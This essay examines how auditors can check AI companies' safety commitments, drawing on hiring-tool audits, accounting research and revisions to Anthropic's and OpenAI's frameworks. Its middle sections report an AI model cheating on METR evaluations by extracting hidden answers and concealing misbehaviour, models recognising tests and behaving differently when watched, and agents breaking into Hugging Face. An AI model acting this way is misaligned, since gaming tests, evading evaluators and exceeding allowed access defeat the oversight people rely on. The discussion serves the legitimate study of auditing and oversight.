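Precision therefore explains only part of what went wrong with Local Law 144. The fixed statistics explain why auditors ignored age and disability, but vague scope and weak enforcement probably did more to keep the number of published audits so low. Requiring the same statistics from every auditor also let outsiders compare 116 audits and find their faults, though the comparison was slow because the law didn't standardise the audits' format.

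### Designing around the rule

An employer could keep a hiring tool outside Local Law 144 by giving its score the same weight as an interview, since the rule covers only scores that outweigh every other criterion. The tool would affect hiring almost as much as before, but nobody would have to audit it. There is no count of how many employers do this, but accounting offers better evidence of how people respond to precise rules.

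Suppose a standard requires a company to record a leased machine as a debt if the lease covers at least 75% of the machine's useful life. A manager who wants to report less debt can sign a lease that covers 74%. Accountants call this "structuring" a transaction. A less precise standard might require the company to record the debt if it has in substance bought the machine. The manager then has no number to stay under, but can argue about what "in substance" means.

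*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) examines how managers and auditors behave under precise and imprecise standards. The researchers surveyed 253 auditors at one of the Big 5, then the world's largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, meaning to make its reported profit look higher or lower. In *How Are Earnings Managed?* (2003), the same researchers sorted these attempts by type, such as the treatment of expenses or revenue.

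Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to use structured transactions where standards were precise, and unstructured ones where standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both cases. This makes sense because an auditor can't point to a breach in a 74% lease, and will struggle to prove a manager's judgement wrong under a vague standard.

The results are therefore not an argument for vague standards. Managers tried to manage earnings under both precise and vague standards, and in each case they tended to choose the method that auditors found harder to challenge. Auditors were more likely to demand corrections when they considered the amount material, when the attempt increased the current year's profit, or when the client was small. The last result fits the worry that auditors are more lenient with clients they don't want to lose, although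 they may have had other reasons for not demanding corrections from large clients.

Auditors in the study could describe only the attempts they had noticed and remembered, so the most successful ones are missing. Because every case in the sample was an attempt, the study also can't show which kind of standard leads to less manipulation overall.

An AI company could structure its conduct similarly. If it has promised to run certain tests before offering a model to customers, it could use the model internally for months without testing it. If its safeguards apply only above a certain score, it could release a version that scores just below. An auditor who checks only for compliance with the wording would have to pass the company in both cases.

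### A threshold that depends on the scoring

A numerical capability threshold looks like the most precise trigger a safety framework could have. One candidate is the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure how well AI agents handle long tasks. It is the time a person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

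Suppose a company promises to add safeguards when a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Hypothetical 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
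| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Missed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Crossed |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

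Two competent auditors with the same test records could therefore disagree about whether the company had to act, so the 40-hour threshold is not very precise. The company could solve this by writing METR's standard method into the commitment, but then the more often a model cheats on tasks it could have completed honestly, the less capable it appears, and frequent cheating is itself a reason for more safeguards. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever sets up the test can influence the result before anyone scores it.

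METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor who could consider only the time horizon would have had nothing reliable to report. However, METR's judgement depended on scores that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

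Capability measures can also quickly stop giving usable estimates. In November 2025, METR could still give a usable estimate of the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, whereas for the 71-hour estimate, made only seven months later, it is almost 900 times the bottom.

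Part of the problem is that METR's test has too few long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test contains over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and an entire day. A 40-hour threshold is well beyond the longest tasks, so any estimate that high is an extrapolation. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A company could keep a promise to run this test on every model long after the results stopped distinguishing between capable models.

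### Models that recognise a test

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Researchers call a model's ability to tell it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This matters to an auditor because a test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way when people use it.

Suppose a company promises that its model will give dangerous help in no more than 3% of attempts, and the true rate in use is 10%. The model recognises 80% of the auditor's test prompts as tests and gives dangerous help on only 1% of those. On the other 20%, it behaves as it does in use. The auditor measures

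0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

and passes the company. Using 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would make the auditor more certain of the 2.8% without bringing it any closer to 10%. This differs from the sampling problem with approval records, which a larger sample can solve.

These numbers are invented, but Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download, from seven families. To check whether the models were just reacting to superficial features of a test, such as its format, the researchers rewrote the prompts, and the signs of evaluation awareness remained. They could also strengthen or weaken these signs through activation steering,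 which means altering a model's internal calculations while it runs.

It may not matter much to an auditor whether a model recognises a test or merely reacts to its format, because either way the test measures behaviour under conditions that users rarely create.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models interpret tests in different ways, which affect their behaviour differently. According to its subtitle, "capabilities framing predicts compliance", so a model that takes a dangerous request for a test of its abilities may be more willing to answer. This could make it look more dangerous than it is in use. The paper recommends that evaluators report how a model interpreted the tests, because a single rate of awareness hides these differences. Researchers are also developing better ways to measure the problem,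 including a benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

Evaluation awareness also makes a clean result harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators can't check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Under a commitment that sets a maximum rate of bad behaviour in a fixed test, the lower rate would simply count as an improvement.

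### How far the remedies go

An auditor can use a private test set so that the company can't train its model on the questions or prepare for them individually. This makes the results more trustworthy for the failures the standard names, but the test still doesn't check for any others. If the standard covers only 40% of the risk, the private test also covers only 40%.

Secrecy also works less well with AI agents than with people sitting an exam. METR hid its test code and answers, but GPT-5.6 Sol found some of them during the test. A model may also recognise an unfamiliar test from its general style. Outsiders also can't examine a secret test. Because Gerchick and colleagues could read how hiring auditors had produced their data, they discovered that some audits used random scores. An auditor could reduce this problem by showing the private test to a second independent reviewer, or by publishing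 old questions when new ones replace them.

**Open-ended probing beside fixed checks.** If the auditor in the first example also used open-ended probing, it would catch 20% of the unnamed failures and 20% of the named failures that the fixed checks miss. The detection rate for named failures would rise from 90% to 92%. The auditor would then detect 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.2, or about 49%, of all failures, assuming that the two methods miss failures independently.

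| Audit | Failures caught at first | After the company shifts its effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks only | 36% | 18% |
| Open-ended probing only | 20% | 20% |
| Both, each with its own full budget | 49% | 34% |
| Both on one shared budget, each half as effective | 26% | 18% |

If the auditor has enough money for both fixed checks and probing, using both is better than using either alone, and remains much more effective when the company shifts its effort. But if the two methods have to share a budget, and halving the money for each also halves what it finds, the auditor would do better to choose one. Combining them makes the most sense when the fixed checks are cheap. For example, calculating impact ratios from existing records costs little, so most of the budget could go towards probing.

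Permitting auditors to probe isn't enough. Local Law 144 lets them go beyond the required statistics, but almost none have. An auditor paid by the employer and competing with others who offer the minimum has little reason to do extra work that could embarrass the client. A standard would have to require some open-ended work, perhaps by setting a fixed number of days for it and asking the auditor to report how it used them.

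An employer may not keep using a hiring tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. This should keep the evidence recent, but Gerchick and colleagues could locate a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the original. The formula has no time limit, so a new audit repeats the omissions of the old one.

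An expiry date on the measure itself would be more useful for frontier AI. METR's time horizon went from usable to unreliable in seven months, so even an annual review could have come too late. A company could instead promise to stop relying on a threshold as soon as the evaluator reports that a model is beyond the test's reliable range, but it would also have to say what happens next. If the threshold lapsed, the company would face fewer restrictions just as its models became too capable to measure. Treating the threshold as crossed until a better test exists would be safer, but it would sometimes impose costly safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

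Lawmakers can keep a precise audit requirement and add a broad prohibition to cover what it leaves out, which also saves them from drafting a rule for every rare failure. Under New York City's guidance on Local Law 144, employers don't have to act on the results of a bias audit. But New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to state that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended that effect. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that the state law makes it riskier to keep using a tool after the data has shown such an effect.

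Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use zip codes as a proxy for one, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer can't escape a duty like this by calculating the right statistics or giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

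However, a broad prohibition doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for the problem. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool treated people their age badly, so illegal failures that the audit omits can remain hidden. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on effects rather than intent.

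A general duty can discourage the audits it is meant to support. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing a poor impact ratio gives regulators and claimants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost an employer far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day for not publishing an audit. Lawyers might therefore advise an employer to keep its audit private. Lawmakers could offer some legal protection to employers that publish poor results and fix the tool quickly, but applicants the tool had already rejected would then have a weaker claim.

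## How the prospect of an audit changes the commitments companies write

An AI company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, whereas employers in New York City can't change which statistics Local Law 144 requires. An AI company that expects an audit to go badly can change either its conduct or its commitment, and changing the commitment may be easier.

### Why vague wording can pay

Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise that it "will" run a certain test before every release. It sees a 10% chance of missing a test at some point in the year, and expects that getting caught would cost it $20 million in fines, lost business and bad publicity. Without an audit, outsiders would discover the breach 20% of the time, so the promise has an expected cost of

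0.1 × 0.2 × $20 million = $0.4 million.

An auditor who can read the test logs would discover the breach 80% of the time, which raises the expected cost to $1.6 million. If the promise earns the company public trust worth $1 million, it is worth making only without an audit. If the company instead writes that it "may" run the test, no auditor can find a breach, so the expected cost is zero.

The company could also keep its promise more reliably, which is what an audit is meant to achieve. In this example, it would have to cut the chance of missing a test from 10% to about 6% to break even. That may be easy for a routine test, but much harder for a commitment to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. Companies are therefore most tempted to reword their most demanding commitments.

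A company can also lower its risk of failing an audit, while keeping its wording precise, by promising a process instead of a result. It can't be sure that nobody will steal its model weights, but it can be fairly sure of publishing a security report on time.

Ambiguous wording helps a company defend itself when someone accuses it of breaking a commitment. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research by the model, which the framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards apply only if the model can also operate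 independently for long periods. OpenAI had published this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

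OpenAI also said it has no definitive way to measure this kind of independence, so an auditor who accepted its interpretation would struggle to tell whether the safeguards were required. A California law, SB 53, has required large AI companies to follow their own frameworks since January 2026, so a breach could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The framework dates from April 2025, more than eight months before the law took effect, so the potential penalty doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the clause vaguely to protect itself.

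### What the revisions changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, had gone through nine versions by July 2026. The early versions relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The table uses Anthropic's own changelog to compare what an auditor could check before and after the main changes. It also includes one clause from OpenAI.

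| Revision | What an auditor could check before | What an auditor could check after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: effort put into tests | Whether it used 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance | Whether its effort matched what a real attacker would make, which takes judgement |
| Anthropic, October 2024: frequency of tests | Whether it reassessed a model after three months of post-training improvements | Whether it did so after six months of them |
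| Anthropic, March 2025: tests for the next level | Whether these tests existed by the time it developed models at the current level | Whether it reconsidered its thresholds when it upgraded its safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025: theft by insiders | Whether ASL-3 security would stop a sophisticated employee who wasn't working for a state | Nothing about sophisticated employees, because the standard excludes them |
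| Anthropic, February 2026: pausing | Whether it had the required safeguards before training or releasing a more dangerous model, unless an exception applied | Whether it published its Risk Reports on time and, in a few scenarios, whether it delayed |
| OpenAI, April 2025: release | Whether it released any model it rated above "medium risk" | Whether it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger or, for a critical-risk model, whether a rival had already released a similar one |

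Only some of these changes made a commitment vaguer. An auditor can check a six-month limit as easily as a three-month one. Excluding insiders narrowed the security standard, but it also made the standard more precise, because Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether it covered insiders.

The largest change was to the pledge to pause. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as stating that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An auditor would therefore have needed to know a good deal about competitors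 to prove that Anthropic had broken the pledge.

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It admits it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition is met.

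Auditors gained some precise commitments in return, such as the schedule for Risk Reports. When Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significant additional risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to share unredacted reports with "regular-clearance staff", which it changed in version 3.4 to at least 200 employees. A reviewer can check that number more easily, although the change may have reduced how many people see the report. Overall, Anthropic's commitments became more precise about documents while placing fewer restrictions on training and release.

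OpenAI's release clause, which Fortune (2025) describes, used to require a comparison of two facts but now requires a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) nevertheless presents the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" and "clearer operational guidance". One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

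The revised framework does contain a pledge to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level, though auditors could disagree about what it requires. OpenAI must halt until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards for that level. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode takes this to mean that the safeguards must be in place, but an auditor who read it literally might accept a document describing them. The threshold is also open to dispute. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts thought the models had reached it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that even the Midas Project's founder, who agreed with them, considered this debatable. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

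### Learning, competition or fear of auditors?

Anthropic has given technical reasons for many of its changes. It found that predefined tests could miss new risks and went out of date quickly, and that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It excluded insiders because it thought biological misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. These reasons are plausible, but Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories without an explanation.

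For the pause pledge, Anthropic gives three reasons: its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, governments had not acted, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

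The timing of the revisions suggests that legal audits were not the main cause. Anthropic began loosening its testing rules in October 2024, over a year before SB 53 took effect, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pushing for it in February 2025. The revisions fit better with companies nearing thresholds that would require burdensome measures. Anthropic dropped its deadline for defining the next level's tests less than two months before it activated ASL-3, and excluded insiders in the month of the activation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, just as its models were approaching the critical thresholds. But a company that fears auditors also has most reason to revise a promise just before it has to keep it, so the timing doesn't rule out that motive.

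Karnofsky comes closest to describing such a fear. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would have forced Anthropic to pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure came from the consequences of pausing rather than from an auditor, but an independent auditor would have made it harder for Anthropic to give in. He argues that Anthropic can be more honest in its Risk Reports now that admitting a danger doesn't automatically force it to stop. If he is right, a less binding commitment could give auditors better information but less power to act on it.

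He is more direct about why Anthropic promised external reviews of its Risk Reports only for extremely capable models. He calls these reviews "high-stakes" because an unreasonable reviewer would have great credibility, and Anthropic would find it hard to respond publicly without revealing sensitive details. He also cites a lack of experience and the difficulty of finding reviewers without conflicts of interest, and says Anthropic intended to start regular reviews before it had to. His account is good evidence that wariness of reviewers helped limit the promise of reviews, but not that it affected the pause pledge.

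Several of the procedures that Anthropic's annual compliance reviewer checks became more precise, while Anthropic weakened its substantive commitments the most. This suggests that fear of auditors was not its main motive, since that fear should have made the clauses they check the vaguest. However, Anthropic also decides what the reviewer examines, so it may have limited the review to promises it was confident of keeping.

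Strict rules that bind every company should appeal to one that mainly fears its competitors, but not to one that mainly fears auditors. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in late 2026 so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed a set capability limit. The proposal is only weak evidence that competition is the main concern, because OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced. OpenAI also wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures it has published. Distinguishing a fear of audits from the reasons companies give would require internal drafts or legal advice.

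### Vague commitments as first drafts

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defends vague early commitments. He compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify a limited set of ways to damage a reactor core. The risks from AI are broader, and many concern models that don't exist yet, so there are no accidents to study. Understanding them well could take decades. He therefore wants companies to treat their commitments like a software company's "minimum viable product", a rough first version released early and then improved. He argues that critics should focus less on whether a framework is rigorous and more on how often the company revises it and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

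Google DeepMind's first framework, from early 2024, is one of his examples. By his description, it lists capabilities that the company intends to test for and stronger safeguards that "could be required" depending on the results. An auditor could check whether Google DeepMind ran the tests, but could hardly fault it for not adding the safeguards. If the framework instead said that the safeguards "will be required" after a given result, the auditor could compare the date of that result with the date the safeguards took effect. Google DeepMind called the framework "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly". Fear of audits is a weak explanation for vague wording this early, because few people could demand an audit at the time.

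A draft commitment also needs a date by which it becomes testable, or an auditor can't distinguish unfinished work from permanent vagueness. Anthropic does well at revising its commitments often, but less well at resolving open questions. It originally left ASL-4 largely undefined and promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise set a suitable deadline, but Anthropic removed it shortly before activating ASL-3. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels, and it added new thresholds in the same revision. But it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and version 3.0 abandoned them.

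Drawing on his later experience at Anthropic, Karnofsky responds that rigid commitments can lead staff to satisfy the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, or take them away from more useful safety work. A deadline could similarly force a company to adopt a bad test. To avoid this, the company could promise to publish, by a certain date, either a test or an explanation of why no adequate test exists and what precautions it will take meanwhile. An auditor could check that promise even if the science was immature. But the company could still delete the date unless a law or contract prevented it.

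### What pushes companies towards precision

Laws can require a framework to cover risks that a company would prefer to leave out. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, explaining that such risks did not "fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. This framework covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). The legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to restore much of what it had dropped voluntarily.

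Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate document from its voluntary commitments. Companies may be more willing to make ambitious voluntary promises if those promises stay out of the legal document, but an auditor who works only from the legal document might never test them.

Public scoring can penalize vague wording, since Stelling and colleagues give "we will" more credit than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies but still dropped its pause pledge. The change drew criticism, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. Such criticism can also discourage companies from making ambitious promises. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat every later loosening as dishonourable.

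Customers and insurers could also demand more precise commitments. A hospital buying an AI model might want a promise precise enough to enforce in court, and an insurer might refuse to pay for an incident if the developer had skipped a named test. But Anthropic doesn't mention pressure from either group in its changelog up to version 3.0.

A serious incident can lead companies to write more specific commitments, though not consistently. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face break-in it has monitored every internal deployment in which its frontier models use tools. An auditor could compare a list of those deployments with the monitoring records. But OpenAI also says in the post that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group, and an auditor could not test that statement.

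Reviewers could put more regular pressure on companies by listing every commitment they couldn't test, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer had examined OpenAI's framework in 2025, the list might have included the clause about safeguards against deceptive models. OpenAI would then have had to clarify it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex or explain why it hadn't. The list would have to be public, because a company could quietly ignore a private one. The reviewer should also compare each new framework with the old one, since a company could otherwise shorten the list by deleting the commitments on it.

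## How regulators decide how much detail to write into a rule

A regulator writing a rule for a whole industry has to decide in advance how much to define and how much to leave to companies, auditors and courts, whereas a company can redraft a vague commitment after a reviewer complains about it. The regulator's choice determines who decides what a phrase like "adequate safeguards" means, and when.

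### When detail pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analysed this choice in terms of costs. It distinguished between rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and standards, whose content is settled afterwards. Kaplow's rules correspond to detailed rules, and his standards to open-ended duties.

A detailed rule takes more work to write than an open-ended duty, because the regulator has to study the problem and choose an answer in advance. But an open-ended duty takes more work to apply, because each company needs advice on what it requires and each auditor has to work out an answer again. The regulator drafts a rule once, while companies and auditors have to interpret it at every audit, so detail is worth more when people will apply the rule often.

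Suppose a detailed rule on testing frontier models would cost $10 million more to draft than an open-ended duty, and would save $1 million on each audit. If five companies have an audit every year, the rule breaks even after

$10 million / (5 × $1 million) = 2 years.

If a new kind of model makes the rule obsolete after one year, it will have saved only $5 million, for a net loss of $5 million. Revisions also delay any net saving. If the regulator has to spend $3 million on them every year after the first, the rule doesn't produce a net saving until its fourth year.

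In an industry with many audits, even a small saving per audit can cover the cost of a rule. If 200 employers have a hiring tool audited each year, a rule that saves $50,000 per audit recovers its $10 million cost in the first year. This is one reason fixed statistics make more sense for hiring tools than for frontier models, which far fewer companies build.

The calculation assumes that both kinds of audit prevent harm equally well, and a small difference in prevention could outweigh the savings. If the detailed rule led auditors to miss something that raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $10 million a year, twice what the rule saves. An open-ended duty could do as much damage by letting companies do more unsafe things without penalty. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much each audit covers, as in the earlier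 comparison of precise and open-ended audits.

The regulator pays to draft a detailed rule, while the companies save on their audits. A regulator with a tight budget may therefore choose an open-ended duty even when a detailed rule would be cheaper overall. If the duty takes account of what each company can afford, companies also have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

Kaplow distinguishes when a decision is made from how complex it is. Speed limits and tax codes are both fixed in advance, but a speed limit is simple and a tax code is very complex. A judge deciding afterward whether someone drove at a "reasonable" speed could weigh ten factors or only one. Complaints that a rule covers too much or too little are therefore often complaints that it is too simple. New York City's hiring audits leave out age and disability, but the city could have required statistics on both without giving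 auditors more discretion.

### Three tests of a rule

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to real situations without too much effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted. Transparency is the closest of the three to what precision means when it refers to agreement between auditors.

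Diver illustrates these qualities with three possible rules on when airline pilots must retire. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of accidents they cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements.

| Who may not fly | Clear? | Easy to apply? | Matched to its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone past their 60th birthday | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds safe older pilots and may let unsafe younger ones continue |
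| Anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident | No | Less than it seems, since one judgement may depend on many others | It appears to be, but people will interpret it differently |
| Anyone with a listed combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures | Yes | No | Possibly well |

It is hard to write a rule on which AI models need outside testing that is both accurate and easy to apply. A rule covering every model that cost more than $100 million to train is clear and easy to check, but it misses a dangerous model that cost $90 million. A rule covering every model that poses an unreasonable risk would include that model, if people could agree that it was dangerous. A rule based on a table of scores from forty capability tests might pick out the right models, but someone would have to run all forty tests.

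Compromises tend to bring back the conflict between making a rule clear, making it easy to apply and matching it to its purpose. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, the rule becomes unclear again. A list of factors, such as age, skill and experience, adds little to the "unreasonable risk" wording unless the regulator also specifies how much each factor counts. Specifying these weights makes the rule harder to apply or less well matched to its purpose.

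Diver suggests an experiment that could measure all three qualities. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's users and record how often they agreed with each other (transparency), how often they agreed with the rule's author (congruence), and how long they took (accessibility). He considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but a regulator could run a small version with a few audit firms before a rule took effect. If every firm passed a company that the rule's author had meant to fail, the wording would be transparent but not congruent.

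The importance of each quality depends on how much harm results from getting it wrong. Diver expects clear rules where people can easily conceal harmful conduct, such as the unsafe transport of chemicals, and where officials must handle many cases. Where misclassifying a case would do serious harm, he expects flexible or intricate rules. Legislatures and other large bodies also tend towards vague wording because it leaves their members less to agree on.

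Frontier AI gives regulators reasons to write both clear and flexible rules. A company can easily conceal how it uses a model internally, which favours a clear rule. But clearing a dangerous model or blocking a useful one could do great harm, and there are too few companies to create a large caseload. Both of these favour flexibility. Approving a model for release would also resemble granting a licence, and Diver expects licensing rules to be less clear than prohibitions, partly because licensing requires a prediction about the future. A regulator might therefore write a clear rule about logging internal use and a more flexible one about whether a model is safe to release.

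Diver based his article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. The Conference has generally favoured precise rules. Diver was more cautious, concluding that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule and that generalisations about it are "inherently suspect".

### Instructions for the auditor

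An agency writes some rules for the public and others for the officials who enforce them. Diver argues that the rules for officials can usually be less precise because the agency selects, trains and supervises its own staff. Inspectors at remote sites are an exception, because detailed written guidance has to make up for the lack of close supervision.

Private auditors are more like these remote inspectors than office staff. They work for competing firms, the regulator doesn't supervise them day to day, and the audited company usually pays them. This is a reason to give them detailed procedures even when the company's own duty is open-ended. But the European Commission took roughly this approach to audits of systemic risk, and most auditors still avoided judging whether platforms had done enough about the risks.

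US regulators have tried both more and less detailed rules for financial audits. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required auditors of many listed companies to report on internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, issued Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2004. Companies complained that the audits were too expensive and that auditors spent too much time on controls that mattered little. In 2007 the board replaced the standard with the less prescriptive Auditing Standard No. 5, which required auditors to start from the financial statements and concentrate on the controls whose failure was most likely to cause a material error.

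The change is a useful test because the auditors' instructions changed while companies' basic duty to maintain effective controls stayed the same. But a simple comparison of audits before and after 2007 could be misleading. Companies and auditors had gained three years of practice, managers received new official guidance in the same year, and the financial crisis soon put pressure on costs. Lower fees could mean that auditors had cut unnecessary work or useful work. Auditors could report fewer weaknesses because controls had improved or because they were checking less. One way to tell is to count how often companies with clean reports later had to correct their accounts.

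### Actions, outcomes or management systems

The regulator also has to decide what the detail should be about. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulation by the stage of a company's work it targets. A regulator can tell companies how to plan, how to act, or what results to achieve.

| What the regulator prescribes | What an auditor examines | When Coglianese and Lazer expect it to work |
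|---|---|---|
| Actions or technologies | Whether the company took the required steps or installed the required equipment | Companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Outcomes | Measurements of the result, such as a factory's emissions | The government can measure the result, or a good proxy for it, at a reasonable cost |
| A management system | The company's plan and, if the company must carry it out, its records and practice | Results are hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly, provided the government can monitor the planning, the implementation or both |

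Food safety regulation is an example of the third option. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each firm identifies what could contaminate its food at each stage of production and chooses the points where it can control these hazards. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do if the limit is not met. Government inspectors can review the plan and its records, take samples, and observe the work. They don't have to approve the plan in advance, but they can later find it inadequate.

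A frontier company's safety framework has a similar structure, but it uses capability thresholds instead of a food processor's limits. Coglianese and Lazer studied food, chemicals and pollution, but their conditions for using this kind of regulation suggest that it also suits frontier AI. Nobody can easily measure the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and AI changes too quickly for a fixed list of actions to stay useful for long.

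A requirement to plan may be enough when carrying out the plan also benefits the company. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to follow their plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. That figure is self-reported, and it includes facilities even if they completed only a few of their projects. Using fewer chemicals can save a firm money, whereas an AI company that delays a model usually loses revenue.

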